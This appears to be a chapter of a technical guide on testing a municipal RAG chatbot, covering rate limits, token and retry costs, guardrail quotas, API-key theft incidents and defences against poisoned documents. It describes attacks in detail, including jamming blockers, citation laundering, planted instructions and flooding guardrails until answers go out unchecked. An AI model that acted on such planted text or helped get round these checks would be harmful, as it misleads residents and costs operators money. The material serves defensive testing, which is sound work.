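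Some systems start the window at each user's first message. The documentation of a chat template on Mintlify describes such a counter, which expires a fixed time after it starts. Window boundaries then differ between users, but a user can still send a double burst. The template sets the expiry time only once per window. If every message reset it, someone who kept chatting would never get a new allowance.

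A sliding window counts the requests from the hour (or minute) before each new one, so it never admits more than L in any such period. The server has to store the time of every request, which takes memory. A cheaper version estimates the count from two fixed windows:

estimated count = requests in this window + (share of the previous window that lies within the last hour × requests in the previous window)

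At 15 minutes past the hour, with 5 requests so far this hour and 16 in the previous hour, the estimate is 5 + 0.75 × 16 = 17.

A token bucket gives each user a store of credits. Programmers call these credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. The store holds at most B credits and refills at a steady rate r. When a request arrives, the program calculates

credits = min(B, credits left after the last request + r × time since the last request)

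If the result is at least 1, the program admits the request and subtracts 1. It therefore admits at most B + r × t requests from one user over a period t. With B = 5 and r = 20 per hour, a resident can ask five questions in quick succession and then one every three minutes, up to 25 in an hour.

The tester should work out this maximum for the chatbot's own settings, because the limit may be far too high. Conferbot, a chatbot company, recommends a capacity of 10 to 30 credits and a refill of 1 to 2 per second. The upper values let one user send 30 + 2 × 3,600 = 7,230 questions an hour. That rate may suit a bot that picks from prepared replies, but at 1 cent a question, one user could spend about 72 euros of the town's money every hour.

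### Requests that the counter misses

A service that runs on several servers may count requests separately on each. GOV.UK, the British government's website, documents this problem with its own servers on its manual page *Rate Limiting*. Pages with forms have a limit of 6 requests a minute per address, but the servers that apply the limit can't share their counts. If the system spreads a burst of requests evenly among them, the real limit is in theory 6 times the number of servers, or 60 a minute with ten servers.

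To test whether a rate limit holds, the tester sends many simultaneous requests from one IP address through the chatbot's normal entrance and counts how many the chatbot accepts. If the town's chatbot runs on four servers and accepts 80 questions when its limit is 20, the servers are counting separately. The fix is to have all the servers share a single counter. GOV.UK does this for its contact form, which allows only one message a minute per IP address or email address.

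A shared counter can still miss requests if the program updates it too late. The example code in thoughtbot's *Your chat bot needs a better rate limit strategy* checks a user's count, sends the question to the model, and adds 1 to the count after the answer arrives. If the answer takes five seconds, every question that arrives in that time passes the check against the old count. The template on Mintlify prevents this by adding 1 before it checks the total. A tester who waits for each answer before sending the next question will not find the flaw, so this test also needs simultaneous requests.

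Developers may also limit one route into a service and forget another. LibreChat, an open-source chat program, had a flaw that let users exhaust the server by rapidly copying conversations. The developers added limits to the "fork" function. NVD's *CVE-2026-54037 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that they added none to the "duplicate" function, which is in the same file and performs the same resource-intensive database operations. Any logged-in user could get around the limits by duplicating conversations instead, until version 0.8.4-rc1 fixed the flaw. The tester should list every route that leads to resource-intensive work, including old versions of the interface, and try each one. Applying the limit where that work starts is safer, because all the routes pass through that point.

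Finally, the counter may count requests correctly but assign them to the wrong person. Corgea's *Fleet has a rate limiting bypass via untrusted client IP headers* describes a 2026 flaw in Fleet, a program for managing an organisation's computers. Fleet took each visitor's address from the request's headers, which are lines of information that the sender can write, so a sender could appear to be a new visitor every time. Any web service that limits use by address, including a chatbot, can make this mistake. The fix is to accept the address only from the operator's own equipment. On the private copy, the tester checks that changing these headers doesn't produce a new allowance.

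Even a genuine IP address does not reliably identify one person. An attacker can rent many addresses, and thirty people in the town library may share one and use up its limit of 20 questions in minutes. Requiring a login helps if accounts are hard to create, but it puts off some residents. The town could keep the limit per address, raise it for the library, and rely on the spending cap to stop an attacker who has many addresses.

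### Questions that cost more than others

A limit on requests counts all questions equally, although one may use many times as many tokens as another. In the town's chatbot, an ordinary prompt has 1,000 tokens. A user who adds a text of 20,000 tokens makes the prompt 21 times as long, and 20 such prompts an hour total 420,000 tokens. thoughtbot argues that a chatbot needs a limit on tokens as well as requests.

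People have a reason to send such requests even when they mean the operator no harm. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) describes outsiders who use companies' support chatbots for unrelated work at the companies' expense. It also warns of "denial of wallet" attacks, in which someone floods a pay-as-you-go service to run up the operator's bill. CIO notes that every way of locking down a chatbot has drawbacks, and some could undermine the business case for having one.

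The answer's length matters as well, since providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. In the Ask Astro audit, users could make the model that rewords questions produce excessive output. The tester therefore looks for the longest question and the longest answer that the chatbot allows at every step that uses a model. Developers can fix the problem by capping both lengths and giving each user a token allowance. Since the answer's length isn't known in advance, the program can deduct the maximum from the allowance before the model starts and return the unused part afterwards.

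Long conversations are a less obvious cost. Many chatbots send the model the whole conversation at every turn, because the model keeps no memory of earlier turns. If each of n turns adds m tokens, the model reads

m × (1 + 2 + … + n) = m × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens

If each turn resends the whole conversation, 50 turns of 500 tokens add up to 637,500 input tokens, although the conversation itself contains only 25,000. Doubling the number of turns to 100 roughly quadruples the total, to 2,525,000. Under a limit on requests, the 50th turn would count the same as the first, although it sends the model 50 times as much text.

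The tester runs one scripted conversation to the maximum length the chatbot allows and plots the tokens used per turn. If tokens per turn keep rising, the chatbot needs a cap. Sending only the ten most recent turns would reduce the 637,500 tokens to 227,500, though the model would lose whatever the resident said earlier. The town could also end each conversation after 20 turns, which few residents are likely to reach when asking about parking.

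### Retries and the quota behind the chatbot

Most chatbots run on a language model rented from a provider, which sets its own limits on requests and tokens. When the provider refuses a request, the program usually tries again. Retries help after a brief fault but make an overload worse. If the website, the server behind it and the provider's software library each make up to three attempts for every request they receive, one question can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls.

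The tester measures how many calls one question triggers by replacing the provider with a stand-in that refuses every call and counting the calls it receives. The fix is to let only one part of the system retry, with a low maximum. AWS's *Quotas*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation, recommends exponential backoff with jitter, which means roughly doubling the wait after each refusal and adding a random amount so that many programs don't all retry at once.

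All the residents share the provider's quota, which belongs to the operator's account, so one user can use it up and leave the chatbot unable to answer anyone. The quota also covers fewer questions than it seems to, because one question can take several calls to the language model. GOV.UK Chat, for example, makes one extra call to check for attempts to trick the chatbot and another to check the finished answer, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. If a question takes four calls, a quota of 400 calls a minute is enough for 100 questions. A check that runs the model again for each source uses even more calls. Guo's defence against citation laundering needs four runs of the model for an answer based on three documents.

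The GOV.UK Chat team considered rate limits when it designed its output check. Its decision record *Output guardrails* (2024) compares a separate model call for each rule with one call that covers all the rules. The team chose the single call, which used less of the rate limit, cost less and was faster. It accepted that a combined check would be less transparent and that the complicated prompt might cause failures.

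A month earlier, the team had decided to show an error message if the chatbot reached OpenAI's rate limit, and to ask OpenAI for a higher limit around the launch. *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) calls reaching the limit highly unlikely, since the first release would be open to a fixed number of users. If an attack or sudden popularity exhausted the limit, staff would have to switch off the application by hand, and the chatbot would quickly use up its prepaid allowance. The team promised a feature to handle heavy load before a full public launch.

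This was a reasonable choice for a closed trial. The prepaid allowance also limited the loss, because an attack could use up the credit but not create an unlimited debt. For a public chatbot, the manual switch is the weak part, because someone has to be awake and notice the attack. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the system coped comfortably with demand in two pilots. The system has since moved to Anthropic models on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Coping with ordinary demand from pilot users is a good sign for normal growth, but little evidence of how the system would handle a flood of requests.

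The tester checks the shared quota by letting one simulated user send as much as the limits allow while others ask ordinary questions. If the others get errors, the operator has to lower the individual limit or reserve part of the quota. An alert at 80% of the quota gives staff some time to react.

### When the guardrail has no quota left

A guardrail that runs as a separate service can have its own quota. AWS limits one of its guardrail services to 1,500 calls a minute per account and region, and may refuse a sudden burst even below that limit. A chatbot that makes three such calls per question would reach the limit at 500 questions a minute.

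If the chatbot's program treats a refused check as a pass, the answer goes out unchecked, which engineers call failing open. An attacker could then flood the chatbot until its guardrail checks are refused, and ask a question whose answer the guardrails would have blocked. A program that fails closed withholds the answer when a check is refused.

A program can miss a failed content check if it looks only at whether the response finished normally. *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a 2024 post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a GPT-4 response that the service marked as finished normally, even though a separate field contained an error and the words "The contents are not filtered". The response was empty, so no unchecked text got out, and the post doesn't establish that a quota caused the error.

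DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from Britain's technology ministry, states that answers go to the user only after they pass the guardrails, so the design fails closed. The tester still has to check this by using a stand-in for the guardrail that in turn refuses the call, responds too late, and returns an empty or garbled verdict. Empty and garbled verdicts matter because the guardrail is often a language model that writes its verdict as text. In GOV.UK Chat, "True" means that the answer broke a rule and "False" means that it is fine. A program that blocks an answer only when it finds the word "True" would let the answer through if the verdict were empty, so the program should instead release an answer only when the verdict exactly matches the one for a pass.

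If the chatbot fails closed, an attacker who exhausts the guardrail's quota can stop it from answering. For the town, this is still better than failing open, because residents can read the council's pages and staff will notice that the chatbot has stopped. The program can also reserve the guardrail calls before it requests an answer from the model. If none are left, it declines at once, and the town doesn't pay for an answer that nobody will see.

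### Bills that no limit stopped

Published incidents show that operators often discover a missing limit when they get the bill. In 2026 the Australian consultant Jesse Davies woke up to a Google Cloud bill of A$25,672.86, despite having set a budget of A$10. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* recounts that an attacker had found an AI application Davies had published months earlier and sent it more than 60,000 requests overnight. The application automatically added the API key (the secret code that identifies a customer to a provider) to every request, so the attacker didn't need to steal it.

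The budget only triggered an alert, which arrived the next morning, after A$10,000 had been charged to Davies's credit card. Another A$15,000 followed during the call to Google's support staff. The account also had a spending cap of $2,000, but Google automatically moved it to a higher tier once spending passed $1,000, which raised the cap to at least $20,000. Google appears to have waived the charge. The average request cost at most 43 Australian cents, so a limit of 1,000 requests a day on the application would have kept the bill to about A$430.

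A stolen key gets around every limit in the chatbot, because the thief sends requests directly to the provider. In March 2026 this happened to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reports that a researcher had put a program for managing AI agents on a public server. A fault in the program silently switched off the login, another case of failing open. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key and got it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of model credits, which the provider had given METR for free.

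The thefts went unnoticed for reasons that could apply to any busy service. METR's staff were used to large volumes and to rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. Not all users could see on the dashboard which requests the provider had refused. Nobody was paying for the credits, so there was no unexpected bill to alert them, and the provider offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and reduced meaningless alerts.

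Smaller customers have had similar losses. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes three developers in Mexico who were charged about 455 times their usual monthly bill in two days in February 2026. In the forum post *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a physician building a medical app reports charges of about $6,700 after an AI coding agent put the API key in the web page's code, where any visitor could read it. Both accounts come from the customers themselves, who attribute the charges to stolen keys.

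A provider's rate limit doesn't solve the problem either. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another customer reports that a stranger used a key to send over a billion requests in about a month. The provider refused 99% of them, and the rest still cost $6,909. The tester can calculate the worst case for any limit:

highest monthly bill = requests allowed per minute × 43,200 minutes in 30 days × highest cost per request

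Even a limit of 60 requests a minute for the whole service allows a bill of 25,920 euros a month if each request costs 1 cent. A spending cap has to block further requests by itself when the money runs out, and the tester should confirm that the provider can't raise the cap automatically.

Attackers systematically look for exposed services. *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, by the security company Intrinsec, cites a test in which Pillar Security set up a decoy resembling an unprotected AI server and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about 40 days. Some of the attackers resold the access they found. The atlas's three cases of stolen or exhausted capacity all come from outside the laboratory, while its two cases of poisoned document collections come from research. Intrinsec selected these cases from public reports, so they don't show how common either attack is. They do suggest that a town with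 a small chatbot shouldn't assume it is too obscure to be attacked.

### What limits do against planted documents

Some attackers question the chatbot repeatedly to improve a planted document, and a rate limit can slow them down. The trial-and-error jamming search by Shafran and colleagues took an average of 160 rounds, each testing 32 versions of the document, for a total of about 5,120 questions. CiteShade, Guo's citation-laundering attack, needed an average of 3.19 questions per planted document, or 2.88 for one variant.

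| Attack | Questions to the chatbot | Time at 6 a minute | Time at 20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming by trial and error | About 5,120 | 14 hours | 256 hours |
| CiteShade | About 3 | About 30 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| False pages tested on a separate model, as in PoisonedRAG | 0 | None | None |

GitLab's *Add rate limit specific troubleshooting tips to Duo Chat Runbook* gives a limit of 160 calls per 8 hours for each logged-in user of the company's programming assistant. This also averages 20 an hour, so the jamming search would take nearly 11 days. If ten separate counters raise GOV.UK's effective limit from 6 a minute to 60, the search would take 85 minutes instead of 14 hours.

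To stop CiteShade, a rate limit would have to allow fewer than three questions, which would make the chatbot useless to residents. The attackers in PoisonedRAG test their false pages on a separate language model, so they don't need to question the chatbot at all. Attackers who jam the chatbot with a planted instruction don't need to question it either. A rate limit therefore helps only against attacks that need many tries, and operators can't count it as a defence against planted documents in general.

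Even there, an attacker with 100 addresses would finish the jamming search in under three hours at the town's limit. But the attacker would be sending the same question every time, which is unusual. The town could count how often each question arrives across all addresses and have someone look when an obscure one arrives hundreds of times in a day.

The schedule for updating the index may protect the town better than the limit on questions, because the attacker has to wait for each new version of the planted document to reach the index. If the index updates once a night and the attacker has one document, trying 5,120 versions would take 14 years, while trying CiteShade's three versions would take three nights. An attacker could avoid the wait by running the search on a copy of the chatbot, but would need to know which model it uses, because the jamming texts transferred poorly between models.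 Shafran and colleagues assumed an index that updates often, and they acknowledge that real attackers may have far fewer questions available. The tester should therefore record how long a changed page takes to appear in the index, along with the limit on questions.

### A load test on a private copy

A load test sends a service more work than it should accept, so it should run on a private copy with its own account. A separate API key may not be enough to protect the live chatbot. AWS's guardrail quota, for example, applies to the whole account in a region, so a test using another key in the same account could still use up the quota that residents depend on.

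1. The tester lists every route into the chatbot, the limits that apply to each, and the number of model and guardrail calls that one question causes.
2. Stand-ins replace the language model, the embedding model and the guardrails. They return prepared text after a realistic delay and record every call. Most of the flood tests run against them and cost almost nothing.
3. The tester makes the stand-ins refuse calls, respond late and return garbled text, and then switches off the shared counter.
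4. A few runs use the real services, because stand-ins can't show how the provider counts tokens or handles bursts. The town sets a ceiling of 50 euros, which it pays in advance with automatic top-ups switched off. The test program adds up its own costs and stops at 40 euros. The other 10 cover requests that are still running.
5. After each flood, the tester measures how long the chatbot takes to return to normal.

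The test program keeps its own accounts because a provider's billing page can lag behind, as Davies's late alert shows.

The town's pass conditions might look like this. The numbers are invented, and each operator has to choose its own.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| 200 simultaneous questions from one address, through all four servers | The chatbot accepts exactly 20 |
| 20 questions just before the full hour and 20 just after it | It accepts no more than 25 in total |
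| The same flood through every route, with changing address headers | No route or header gives a new allowance |
| The longest permitted question, answer and conversation | No single turn costs more than 5 cents |
| The provider refuses every call | One question causes at most 3 calls, and the resident sees a clear message |
| The guardrail refuses, responds late or returns garbled text | No unchecked answer reaches the user |
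| The shared counter stops working | The chatbot accepts no more than 10 questions a minute in total |
| 500 addresses each send 20 questions an hour | Spending stops at 10 euros a day without human action |
| 20 simulated residents ask ordinary questions during the first hour of that flood | At least 18 get an answer within 15 seconds |
| Any flood | An alert reaches a person within 15 minutes |

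The spending cap conflicts with the condition for ordinary residents. At 1 cent per question, a daily budget of 10 euros pays for 1,000 questions, and 500 addresses can use these up in six minutes. The cap then prevents further spending but also closes the chatbot for the rest of the day. The town could divide the daily budget into hourly portions, so that an attack in the morning doesn't close the service in the afternoon. It could also reserve part of each portion for residents who log in. When a portion runs out, the chatbot could show a plain list of matching council pages, which costs far less than a written answer.

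Developers should find out why a test failed before they change a setting. If the chatbot accepts 80 of the 200 simultaneous questions because the four servers each count to 20 separately, halving the limit to 10 would still let 40 through. It would also halve the allowance of any honest resident whose questions all went to one server. After the developers fix the cause, the tester runs the whole table again, including the routes that passed before.

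## Defending the document collection and the retrieval step

Rate limits do little against someone who can prepare a planted document without querying the chatbot, so the town also has to protect its documents and its search. It can act before a document enters the index, while the search ranks passages, while the model writes the answer, and after someone reports a wrong answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of the research, sorts defences in a similar way. Every defence has some drawback in ordinary use. A good test result is stronger evidence for a defence if the test included an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

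### Controlling what enters the index

The simplest defence is to keep text out of the collection. The town could exclude visitors' comments and residents' letters, and hold each new or changed page from the associations until a council employee has read it. If the associations change 30 pages a week and each takes five minutes to read (both figures are invented), the checks take two and a half hours a week. Holding pages may also mean that residents hear about a cancelled event a day late.

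A reviewer will spot an advertisement or an instruction to the chatbot more easily than a wrong fee, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the right one. Restricting sources by subject works better than review for fees. The chatbot could answer questions about fees, deadlines and legal duties only from pages that the council wrote. If a volunteer then published a wrong fee of "90 euros", it wouldn't affect the answer. However, the chatbot couldn't answer a question on these subjects if only an association had covered it.

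The index should also record each passage's publisher, its address, the date the indexing program first found it, and who approved it. A hash, a short code computed from the text, shows whether anyone has changed the page since its review. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls for such checks on origin, arguing that rewording, filters for unnatural text and consistency checks remain ineffective against poisoning. That is too harsh on some of these defences, but unlike all of them, records of origin don't depend on how the attacker words the text. They fail if the attacker takes over a trusted account.

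### Removing copies

A program can compare passages by their embeddings or shared words and keep one from each group of near-copies. This removes the town's old fee lists. It also makes it harder to crowd out other sources, since several planted pages written for one question tend to resemble each other.

When two pages are almost identical, the program should keep the copy from the most trusted publisher. If it keeps the newest one, someone could copy the council's fees page, change 60 to 90, and make the program delete the true page. The program should keep all pages on which different publishers independently state the same fact, because De Stefano and colleagues found that additional genuine documents weakened their attacks.

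*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for near-copies after the search. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding and drops a group whose members are suspiciously alike. In tests on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the attack success rate from 93% to 2% when two of the five passages were planted. With one planted passage, the rate fell only from 73% to 50%, because a single text has no copies to detect. With no attack, the grouping lowered the share of correct answers from 71% to 65%.

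An adaptive attacker would make the planted texts differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues tested this by varying the texts' meaning, logic and style. Their full system, which adds a second stage, still kept the attack success rate at 9% or less on another model. But they used prompts to vary the texts and did not search for wordings that would fall into different groups, so a more determined attacker might do better.

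### Filtering unnatural text

Some planted texts are gibberish, such as the jamming strings that Shafran and colleagues found by trial and error. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, can reveal them. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16, as if the model had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens at each step. Shafran and colleagues calculated the perplexity of about 680 blocker documents and 250 clean ones. The clean documents averaged 16 and the blockers 291. In about 95% of pairs made up of one blocker and one clean document, the blocker had the higher perplexity. (The paper gives this score as 0.05, which is the same result with the labels swapped.)

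A false fee hardly changes a passage's perplexity. Suppose a 30-token passage has a perplexity of 16, and the model assigns "90" a tenth of the probability of "60". If the other probabilities stay the same, changing 60 to 90 multiplies the perplexity by 10^(1/30), or about 1.08, which raises it to about 17. Many honest pages will score higher than that. Zhou and colleagues dispute the clear separation between planted and clean texts in the jamming study. They found considerable overlap, probably because their planted texts included fluent prose.

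A perplexity filter can miss even gibberish if its threshold is too high. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among 1,000 genuine texts. On Natural Questions, the filter then missed nearly every planted text from all nine attacks they tried, including jamming. On another collection, HotpotQA, it caught nearly all the texts from three attacks but missed 90% of the jamming texts. One odd but genuine text, such as a bus timetable, can push this kind of threshold far too high. The town could instead choose the threshold that flags 1% of its own pages and have a person check those.

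Attackers can also search for strings that read naturally. Shafran and colleagues expect such strings to get past a perplexity filter but did not test this. Zhou and colleagues tested one such method, adversarial decoding. With no defence in place, it made Llama 3.1 8B give the attacker's answer to 56% of the Natural Questions set. A perplexity filter takes little enough compute to be worth having, but it mostly stops attackers who don't know about it.

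### Caps, authority and dates in the ranking

The search program can limit how many places one publisher gets. In the beehive example, three planted pages pushed the only relevant passage, the council minutes, into sixth place. If one association published all three and the cap is two, the third page drops out and the minutes return in fifth place. With a cap of c passages per publisher, an attacker who wants to displace a passage at rank r needs

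publishers needed = (k − r + 1) / c, rounded up

For the minutes, that is 3 / 2, which rounds up to two publishers. Someone who can register websites could easily reach that number, since the partisan network that NPR uncovered had 37 sites. The cap would also keep the minutes out if it applied to the council, because the two general pages about allotments would use up the council's places. The town should exempt the council or give it a higher cap.

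Ranking by authority protects official pages more directly. Suppose the town subtracts 0.10 from the similarity score of every association page. Without the subtraction, three planted pages with scores of 0.83 to 0.85 would push the minutes with the permit fee (0.82) out of the top five. With it, the planted pages score 0.73 to 0.75, and all three council passages on resident permits stay in. A planted page would need a score above 0.92 before the subtraction to displace the minutes. But the subtraction also lowers the honest association page on how to apply for a permit from 0.77 to 0.67, which drops it out of the top five. On a subject that only associations write about, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking, because every page loses the same amount. A resident's letter in the minutes would also get the council's authority, unless the indexing program labels it separately.

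Preferring recent pages helps avoid outdated fee lists, but it can also favor a planted page, which is usually newer than the page it contradicts. If the town uses dates, it should take them from its own indexing records, because an attacker can write any date on a page.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence should trust the ranking. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, ignore ranks and dates because attackers can manipulate both. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, reply that web search engines have fought manipulation for over two decades, so reaching first place is much harder than reaching tenth. That argument doesn't apply to the town's index, where rank measures only similarity and a page that opens with the resident's question can rank first. The town would have to make the ranking account for each source's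 authority before it could treat a high rank as a sign of reliability.

### Rewording the question and retrieving more passages

A jamming document often begins with the exact question it targets, so rewording each question before searching weakens the match. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five new versions of each of 50 questions. In most settings, the search still retrieved the jamming document for 59–79% of the new versions, compared with more than 97% of the original questions, but the document jammed only 2–16% of the new versions.

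Rewording also changed results when there was no attack. Depending on the model, 5–14% of questions lost their answer and 6–10% gained one. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the chatbot then said the question was about Passover. Each rewording also needs another call to a language model. An attacker could prepare a blocker for several likely wordings at once, which would take proportionally more work. Shafran and colleagues did not test this. A plainly written page with a false parking fee doesn't depend on the resident's exact words, so rewording would probably do little against it.

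Rewording the documents worked better against jamming, which then affected fewer than 10% of questions in every setting. But the operator would have to rewrite the whole collection, which would be very expensive and could introduce new errors. If the chatbot cites its sources, readers who followed a link would also find different wording from the text the model was given.

As the jamming tests showed, retrieving more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. Even retrieving seven passages (k = 7) made some prompts too long for the older models tested. Today's models accept much longer prompts, so the main drawback is the extra tokens. Other retrieval settings offer little protection. De Stefano and colleagues examined ten parameters of a RAG system, and the combination that did most to stop attacks also severely damaged the system's ability to answer.

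### Teaching the model to ignore planted instructions

Some defences aim to stop the model from obeying a planted document once it reaches the model. Spotlighting marks all retrieved text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. StruQ and SecAlign also separate instructions from data, but they rely on training. StruQ trains the model to give the right response even when the data contains an injected instruction, and SecAlign adds training that makes the wrong response less likely. Shafran and colleagues note that defences based on prompts alone have been less successful than those that train the model.

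StruQ and SecAlign were tested against two kinds of blocker. One contained an explicit order to decline, and the other contained a string found by trial and error. The table shows the share of questions jammed when the attacker wanted the chatbot to say it lacked information.

| Model | Blocker | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Order | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama 7B | String | 60% | 80% | 15% |
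| Llama 3 8B | Order | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | String | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Order | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | String | 35% | 50% | 5% |

SecAlign helped in every case. StruQ stopped most of the orders on two models but none on Llama 7B, although the paper's text says it defeats them. StruQ also seemed to make the strings more effective. The test used only 20 questions, so each answer counts for 5 percentage points and the smaller differences may be due to chance. SecAlign can lead a model to ignore legitimate instructions, and Shafran and colleagues did not measure how it affected ordinary answers.

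None of these methods deals with a page that merely states a false fee, because it contains no instruction to ignore.

### Letting each passage vote

RobustRAG, a defence developed by Xiang and colleagues, gives the model one passage at a time. The model answers the question from that passage alone or outputs "I don't know", so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. A program then combines the answers, in the simplest version by majority vote.

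Suppose k = 5 and each planted page gives the fee as 90 euros. Every planted page that enters the top five pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. The middle column below assumes that all the genuine passages give the correct fee of 60 euros. The last column uses the town's real situation, in which only the fees page (A) and the minutes (C) give the correct fee and the other genuine passages don't state a fee.

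| Planted passages | Votes if every genuine passage gives the fee | Votes in the town's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 for 60, 1 for 90 | 2 for 60, 1 for 90 |
| 2 | 3 for 60, 2 for 90 | 2 for 60, 2 for 90 |
| 3 | 2 for 60, 3 for 90 | 1 for 60, 3 for 90 |

The correct answer is guaranteed to win if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of planted passages. Each planted passage can add only one vote, whatever its content, so the guarantee also holds against an adaptive attacker. It covers two planted passages in the middle column but only one in the town's case, which is more typical. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer.

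Votes are easy to count for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can word the same fact differently, such as "60 euros" and "The annual fee is €60". RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the frequent keywords and asks the model to write a final answer from them. Another version has the model read each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, which also limits the attacker's influence.

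Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of them planted, on 100 questions per collection. They could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but for only 26–36% of Natural Questions. The same systems answered 53–62% of Natural Questions correctly without an attack, so the guarantee covered only about half of the answers that are normally right. Actual attacks did less harm than this worst case allows, succeeding on at most 15% of questions. With five of the ten passages planted, they could not guarantee any correct answers.

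The method also offers some protection against jamming, since a blocker that makes the model say "I don't know" silences only its own passage.

The reported delays and accuracy losses vary widely. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the usual delay, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times, perhaps because they ran the calls one after another. Xiang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on short questions. But when Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Natural Questions with no attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 76% to 45%. The keyword version also complicates citation, because the model writes its final answer without seeing any passage. The program has to track which passages supplied the keywords and attach the citations itself.

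### Where voting breaks down

Some questions can only be answered by combining two passages. Suppose a lodger asks whether lodgers can get a resident permit and what it costs. The parking guide (B) lists who qualifies and the fees page (A) gives the price, but neither page covers both. If the model reads each page separately, it may output "I don't know" both times. A planted page stating that lodgers pay 90 euros covers the whole question, so it would then win the vote by one to none.

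Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones. RobustRAG can also give the model groups of adjacent passages, but this leaves fewer votes. With k = 5 and groups of two, there are only three groups, so two planted passages in different groups can corrupt a majority.

The vote also counts each passage as an independent opinion. An association with four pages about parking gets four votes, and a long article gets several if the indexing program cuts it into overlapping passages. Counting one vote per publisher fixes both problems if the records of origin show which publisher owns each document, but an attacker with many websites still gets many votes.

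Having the model answer from each document separately protects a chatbot only if the program combines the answers safely. De Stefano and colleagues describe an option in LangChain, a widely used toolkit, in which the model answers from each document, scores its own answers, and returns the highest-scoring one. A single planted page could determine the final answer if its confident wording led the model to score that answer highest.

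### Methods that add other evidence

In TrustRAG's second stage, the model writes out information about the subject from its training, checks the retrieved passages for conflicts with it, and chooses which source to rely on. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. A share of 20% means one planted passage.

| Share of passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
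|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

RobustRAG failed on nearly half of the questions even when planted passages were a minority, as the town's tied vote would suggest. TrustRAG looks far better and takes only about twice as long as an undefended system. But it answered 83% of questions correctly even when every passage was planted, so the correct answers must have come mostly from the model's own knowledge. The model could answer 70% of these questions without any documents. The town's parking fee probably wasn't in its training data, so TrustRAG would have much less knowledge to draw on for that question. If the model had learned an old fee, TrustRAG could even reject the correct new one.

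A defense that relies on the model's own knowledge can fail when the planted text contains instructions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes AstuteRAG as combining the model's knowledge with the retrieved passages and looking for conflicts. In Shen and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.2 3B, one planted instruction, placed first among the passages, cut AstuteRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions from 62% to 9%.

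Shen and colleagues' own method, ReliabilityRAG, starts by generating a separate answer from each passage, as RobustRAG does. A small model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the program keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages. In their illustration, the attacker controls two of five passages, and the set of passages 1, 2 and 3 ties with the set of passages 1, 2 and 5. The program keeps the first set because passage 3 ranks above passage 5.

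In the town's case, two planted pages would tie with A and C. The program keeps the council's pages if A still ranks first, but the false ones if a planted page scores above 0.91, so the town would need to rank pages by authority before using the method.

In a test on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, an instruction planted in the first passage cut the undefended system's accuracy from 67% to 31%. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy fell only from 66% to 60%, and an instruction in the tenth passage had little effect. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the selected passages in full when it writes the final answer, so the model can cite them as usual and give longer answers. Biographies written by Llama 3.2 3B scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG.

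ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than a simple vote's. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, that there are many passages, and that the contradiction checker rarely makes a mistake. The checker was right about 91% of the time on ordinary sentences but only 70% on deliberately difficult ones. The proof doesn't cover retrieving as few as five passages (k = 5), where a fifth is one passage.

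A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), draws several groups of three passages and combines their embeddings into one robust summary. For models that the operator can only rent, it turns the summary back into text, which leaves the chatbot with no single source to cite. Its standard test retrieves eight passages and plants 20% of them, rounded down to one, so it can't show how the method copes when many planted passages crowd out other sources.

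### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

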